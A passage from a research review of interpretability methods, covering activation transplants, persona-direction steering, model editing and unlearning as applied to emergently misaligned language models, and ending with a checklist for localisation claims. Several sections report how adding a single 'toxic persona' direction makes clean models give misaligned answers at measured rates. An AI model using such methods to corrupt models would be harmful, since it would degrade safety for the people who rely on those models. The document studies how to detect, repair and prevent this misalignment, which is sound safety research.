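On multiple-choice questions, corruption seemed to succeed completely. The real direction lowered the margin in favour of safe answers from 25.1 to −0.2, while the random direction lowered it only to 19.9. But in the written answers, the real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random one.

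These counts are weak evidence of an asymmetry. Removing the direction from the bad model gained five safe answers, the same number the clean model lost when the direction was added. The interventions differ mainly in unsafe answers, which fell by seven in the bad model and rose by two in the clean one. The random direction accounts for some of the damage to the clean model, but there is no equivalent control for written answers after removal.

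The post gives no result for copying the bad model's 17 heads into the clean model. Its introduction suggests this fails, but the post later lists it as an experiment that could change the conclusion. The claimed asymmetry therefore compares a repair using 17 heads with a corruption using one direction.

The author argues that the adapter overrides the safe behaviour without erasing it, because the weights beneath it are frozen. On this account, repair only has to make the safe behaviour dominant again, while corruption has to add a behaviour that may have no compact form. A crosscoder, a tool that learns features from two models at once, found no feature specific to the harmful model. The two models also agreed on the most likely token 83% of the time on questions unrelated to medicine.

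The author says that a successful reverse copy or an easy repair of a fully fine-tuned model would count against this explanation. Loos and Eberle report results close to both. In the cache test described earlier, copying an adapter-trained Qwen model's full cache into the clean model transferred most of the misalignment, so corruption can work when enough activations are copied. They also fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen and Llama models. Using the clean model's cache for the prompt then cut misaligned answers from 5–8% to at most 2%, while the reverse copy produced at most 1% misaligned answers. Repair was still easier than corruption in that test, although there were no frozen weights to explain the difference.

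### One direction that works both ways

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study misalignment in GPT-4o. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then added each feature's direction to the original model to see which made it misaligned. A "toxic persona" feature was one of the strongest causes of misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

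This search selected features for their effect on behaviour, whereas the average difference in the 17-head experiment includes everything that training changed, whether or not it affects the advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models. The best single features made 24.6% of the aligned Llama's answers misaligned and 16.3% of the aligned Qwen's, compared with up to 27% after harmful fine-tuning. Random features caused almost no misalignment. A single direction can therefore misalign the same two kinds of model that the August experiment used.

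The source of the direction also seems to matter. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a direction from a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on insecure code. When they added it to the clean instruct model, none of 800 answers were misaligned. A persona direction built in the clean model, added at the same strength, raised the rate to 11.5%.

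The order was reversed for repair. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, even though training had changed all its weights. Removing the persona direction built in the clean model didn't help. Drake and Eberstadt suggest, but haven't tested, that directions from a fine-tuned model contain components the clean model doesn't treat as misalignment. That could explain the August result without outvoting.

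Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the opposite asymmetry in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf gave the clean model identical answers after system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, then extracted the main directions in which the two cases differed. Adding these directions to the clean model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector had no effect. Removing them from a fine-tuned model while it wrote answers eliminated only 36% of its misalignment.

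The source of the direction can't be the whole explanation, because Soligo and others had steered a clean 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a direction from its fine-tuned version. The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering could make Qwen3.5-27B misaligned, but had almost no effect at layers 24 and 25. A failed injection at one layer therefore doesn't show that a clean model is hard to corrupt.

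### The most changed parts were not the most useful

In the 17-head experiment, the units that the adapter changed most were not the ones that best repaired the model (rank correlation −0.167). The author takes this as a sign that training built no new mechanism.

There are simpler explanations. The search measured effects for only the 200 most-changed units, so the correlation doesn't cover the other 808. Copied head outputs also depend on earlier layers, as layer 12's output did in the capital-letters example, so a head can matter even if its own weights hardly changed.

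Another problem is that the author describes a rank-1 adapter attached only to feed-forward output matrices. Such an adapter would leave every head's weights unchanged, so there would be no basis for ranking the heads. Loos and Eberle describe Turner and others' recipe as a rank-32 adapter on all linear layers, including attention. If the August models used that recipe, it is less surprising that the search chose heads.

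Vetter and colleagues found a similar mismatch among features. How much a feature changed after harmful fine-tuning did not predict how well it induced misalignment. Features that could induce misalignment also could not always reverse it, since the strongest Qwen feature did not consistently realign the misaligned Qwen models.

### Where a trait is readable and where it is used

The August study also tested whether probes find the layers a model uses. Pairs of system prompts switched sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking on and off in a 28-layer chat model, and a probe at each layer learned to tell the two conditions apart. The separation was greatest at layer 21 for sycophancy and layer 20 for the other two traits.

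To find which parts of the network each trait depended on, the researcher compressed parts of it to 2 bits per weight and compared the drop in the trait with the drop in the score on science questions, which served as a control. Sycophancy was the only trait that fell more than the control in any test. Compressing layer 19 cut sycophancy from 97% to 55%, while the control fell 17 points. Among single components, compressing the feed-forward block at layer 18 and the attention block at layer 14 reduced sycophancy the most relative to the control.

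The reported gap between where probes read a trait and where the model uses it is about six layers. For sycophancy, the gap could be two to nine layers, depending on which damaged part is treated as the location of use. No location of use was identified for the other two traits, so they can't be compared. Some gap is expected, because information written to the residual stream at layer 14 can still be readable at layer 21. The probes may also have detected which system prompt the model had read.

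Even at a single layer, a direction can predict a trait without being useful for steering. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two directions at the same layer that predicted their traits equally well. Only one of them changed the model's behaviour when used for steering.

Switching off nine heads and three feed-forward slices reduced sycophancy from 97% to 78% and lowered the control score by three points. The search had initially selected three heads in layer 0. These passed the science check, but switching them off reduced agreeableness from 99% to between 51% and 82%, which a check on general ability would have missed.

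### Repair and prevention by training

More training can repair a model without using a donor. Wang and colleagues used about 200 benign examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tried to prevent the problem instead. They chose sparse-autoencoder features that could induce misalignment in a clean Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model and reduce it in a misaligned one. While fine-tuning on bad advice, they penalised increases in these features:

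penalty = λ Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ(clean))²

Here zₖ is the activity of feature k, zₖ(clean) is its activity in the clean model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For features that harmful training weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the trained task by 4%, averaged over six kinds of training data. With longer training, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Loos and Eberle report that copying the clean model's activations at the prompt into that model reduced misalignment again, most at earlier layers.

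Nadaf removed the persona directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, which lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so removing the persona directions may have kept it from learning the training task. Editing the weights after training didn't work. In one test, the edited model became misaligned again at the same injection strength as the unedited one.

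Steering a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Random directions caused no such rise. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to training compensating for the negative component that steering creates along the persona direction. Nadaf points out that removing a direction is a different operation from steering against it.

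## When does a transplant point to the wrong place?

Adding a part and removing it can give opposite answers. In the earlier example, refusal needs both a part that detects harmful requests and a part that writes the refusal. Adding only one of them produces no refusal, so neither seems to matter, but removing either one stops refusal, so each seems wholly responsible.

Two redundant parts produce the opposite result. The result also depends on the recipient model. If the base model already had a working detector, adding B alone would be enough, and adding A would do nothing.

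| Donor's parts in the recipient | Both needed | Either is enough | Recipient already has a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first and last of these cases can use the same donor, so where refusal appears to be depends partly on the network that receives the parts.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players, gives each part one share of the credit. It is the part's average effect over every order in which researchers could add the parts. With v as the refusal rate for a given set of parts, A's share is

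½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

When both parts are needed, this is ½(0) + ½(100) = 50 points. When either is enough, it is ½(100) + ½(0), which is also 50. If the recipient already has a detector, A gets 0 and B gets 100. The shares always add up to the total effect, but they hide the difference between needing both parts and needing either. A second number recovers it:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

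This is +100 when both are needed, −100 when either is enough, and 0 in the last case.

The number of possible hybrids doubles with each extra part. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which takes only eight combinations. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) has to approximate Shapley values for whole sets of heads. The seven feed-forward blocks in Zong and colleagues' Qwen pair allow 128 combinations, and a greedy search tests 28 of them. Testing all 128, with repeated runs, would show whether the blocks really interact.

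### Activations unlike any in training

The later layers of a hybrid can receive activations that neither original model would produce. The hybrid's behavior may then reflect how those layers respond to unusual input, not what the transplanted part does.

Zhang and Nanda showed that even within a single model, the result can depend heavily on how the prompt is disrupted. They disrupted the name in prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored the normal activations of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time to see where GPT-2 XL recovered the answer. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added random noise to the name's embeddings, but the peak was much weaker when they replaced the name with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with a similar name.

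In another task, noise made a helpful attention head look harmful, apparently by disrupting the head's usual attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing names instead, because the model then still receives ordinary text. They don't conclude that every result obtained with noise is wrong. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures this problem directly by comparing natural activations with those produced by three common interventions, one of which changes only a single average direction. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three interventions, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

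A transplant between models requires comparing the hybrid's activations with both the donor's and the recipient's, because those should differ if the two models behave differently. It is worrying if the hybrid's activations are far from both. Balogh and Jelasity used detectors to find something similar in stitched image classifiers that still gave the right answers.

### General damage

Researchers usually check for general damage with a control task, but the control has to resemble the behaviour under study.

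Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LACUNA* while testing unlearning methods, which try to remove particular facts from a trained model. Some methods did badly when the facts to remove and the facts to keep were of the same type, such as email addresses. Stronger settings of one method, AlphaEdit, erased both sets almost equally. The researchers therefore used different types of fact for the two sets in all their experiments, which makes it easier for a method to look selective.

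A general-knowledge test is a similarly easy control for refusal. Better controls would include harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, and questions that the model should decline because it can't know the answer. If a transplant changes those responses as much as it changes responses to harmful requests, it has moved or damaged something broader than safety.

### Backup components

Some components do little until another one fails. This behavior, often called self-repair, makes the failed component look unimportant in a necessity test. For example, in one task GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about Mary and John by naming the person to whom John gives some milk. "Name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output, and backup heads can do much the same if the name movers fail.

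One test is to remove the parts already found and repeat the search, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did for safety neurons in vision-language models. Another is path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another and leaves the other routes alone. Researchers can therefore measure a component's direct contribution without counting how the rest of the network responds to its removal. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) used path patching to study how models recall facts.

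### Dormant pathways

Copying a single direction can make a model behave as expected through a route it doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. They call h₁ disconnected because it has no effect on the output, and h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. The network normally passes x to the output only through h₃.

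We can now copy one direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Copying along the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Copying along the direction halfway between the first two values also gives an output of 5. The runs differ along that direction because the disconnected first value differs, and the copy spreads this difference over both values, which switches on the dormant second value. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

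Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. They trained one direction in the layer 8 feed-forward neurons and another in the residual stream after that layer, so that copying the activation along either direction would make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows the fall in the model's preference for the right name. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

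| What they copied | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

One direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, although copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed both tests.

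In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. For example, in the small network, removing the disconnected part from the third value's direction lowers the output from 5 to 1.8.

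That drop occurs only because the remaining direction is shorter than before. Makelov and colleagues describe copying along the whole line it spans, which amounts to restoring its length to 1 and returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expected this rescaling to make the loss larger. But we can't use the small network to show that the test works either. The network has only one output, and therefore only one connected direction, so the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling.

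Wu and colleagues also object that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, too few to count as finding anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a component that removes almost half of the preference is important. Copying the whole layer is the more useful check because it doesn't depend on how researchers split or rescale a direction.

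### Localisation and editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the place where a model stores a fact is not necessarily the best place to change it. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by causal tracing, which adds noise to a name and then restores activations. They then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing a single feed-forward matrix, and repeated this at different layers.

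The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer (correlation −0.13).

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that tracing identifies where activations carry a fact, while editing identifies where a change can override it. Activation copying and weight grafting differ in a similar way.

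ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, can change a fact by editing a layer that never stored it. One possible explanation is that the edit activates a dormant pathway, meaning one that doesn't normally affect the model's output. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction in the model's activations, and that such an intervention can activate a dormant pathway.

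Guo and colleagues replied that the method of localisation matters. They edited Gemma and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change which sport the models associated with particular athletes. To find the layers that look up the sport, they trained probes and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned those layers and, for comparison, the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random.

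Edits to the lookup layers carried over best from sentence completion to multiple-choice questions, beating the other methods by more than 40%. They were also harder to undo. After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited at locations found by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts about the other half, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. This advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers changed every athlete in a sport at once. Still, the results suggest a good location matters more for whether an edit lasts than for whether it works at first.

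Boglioni and colleagues tested this with facts whose location they had fixed in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, chosen for that group. The researchers then used three existing unlearning methods to try to remove some of the details, and measured whether each method changed the weights where those details had been planted more than it changed the others. The best method had an AUC of 0.515, where chance is 0.5.

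Email addresses were hardest to recover when the unlearning method was given the location of the weights to change, but this method did no better than the best existing one on phone numbers and driver's licences. Two of the three unlearning methods choose whole layers or matrices, and the planted weights were scattered at random through all of them, so the low AUC doesn't show that unlearning methods would miss facts learned in the usual way.

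### Many locations for one behaviour

A transplant can work equally well in several places. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads where probes best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a truth direction at these heads made the model's written answers more truthful and informative than adding one at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

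Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads now did about as well as training across every layer, but so did many of the random sets. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five were each enough on their own, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads had beaten the random ones in the original control only because the simple edit suited them. In a fair control, the random parts get the same search and training as the chosen ones.

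It may be common for many circuits to explain the same behavior equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each could be interpreted as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. More than one explanation remained even when only the simplest were kept.

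As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn up to four functions at once, which suggests that requiring a proposed location to explain several related behaviours could narrow the choice. These networks are tiny, though, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ.

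A model sometimes uses different circuits for different examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on one another's examples. A circuit found using direct harmful requests may therefore not be the one that makes the model refuse jailbreaks.

### The score can move the location

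The heads Wang and Veitch chose kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores but had none on written answers. Multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so a transplant can make a true answer more likely than a false one without changing what the model writes, if both answers are very unlikely. In the 17-head experiment, multiple-choice scores also suggested complete corruption, but it hardly appeared in the model's written answers.

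Two measures of a model's output can also disagree. In tests on the "Mary and John" task, Zhang and Nanda found both of the heads known to work against the right answer when they measured the difference between the two names' logits (scores before conversion to probabilities). They found only one when they measured the probability of the right answer, because a probability already close to zero can't fall much further.

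Scoring by activations inside the network can shift the location by many layers. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters through 12 tasks, such as forming the past tense. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, but decoding intermediate activations with the model's output step revealed the answers only at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked even though this decoding method found the answer at no layer. A small nonlinear probe found it in five of those ten.

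Filtering prompts on a single run, as in Zong and colleagues' refusal grafts, can make a transplant appear to have an effect when it has none. If the recipient has a 30% chance of refusing any harmful request, then on a second run it will refuse 30% of the requests it answered on the first. If the donor refuses them all, the measured recovery fraction will be 0.30 even if nothing was transplanted.

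The prompt format also affects the results, as it did when base models accepted wrong suggestions mainly in plain text. A transplant that only makes a base model respond like an assistant could appear to transfer refusal or sycophancy if researchers test it only in chat format.

### Checks for a claim of location

1. **Combinations:** add and remove the parts separately and together, and try a second recipient. This shows whether the parts depend on each other or on the rest of the network.
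2. **Natural activations:** measure how far the hybrid's activations are from both the donor's and the recipient's, to detect input that the later layers never met in training.
3. **Similar controls:** test behaviours close to the one under study, to separate a specific effect from general damage.
4. **A second search:** remove the parts already found and search again for backups.
5. **The whole component:** if copying one direction works, copy all the activations at that location too. If the effect disappears, the direction may be using a dormant pathway.
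6. **Equal treatment for random parts:** give several random sets of the same size the same search and training as the chosen set. One set isn't enough, since it may include an important part by accident, as happened in the caving study.
7. **New prompts and seeds:** repeat the search and report how much the locations overlap, because several circuits may explain the same data.
8. **Written answers:** score them on unfiltered prompts, in chat and plain text, and run the unmodified recipient again on the same prompts. This guards against a location that depends on the score.
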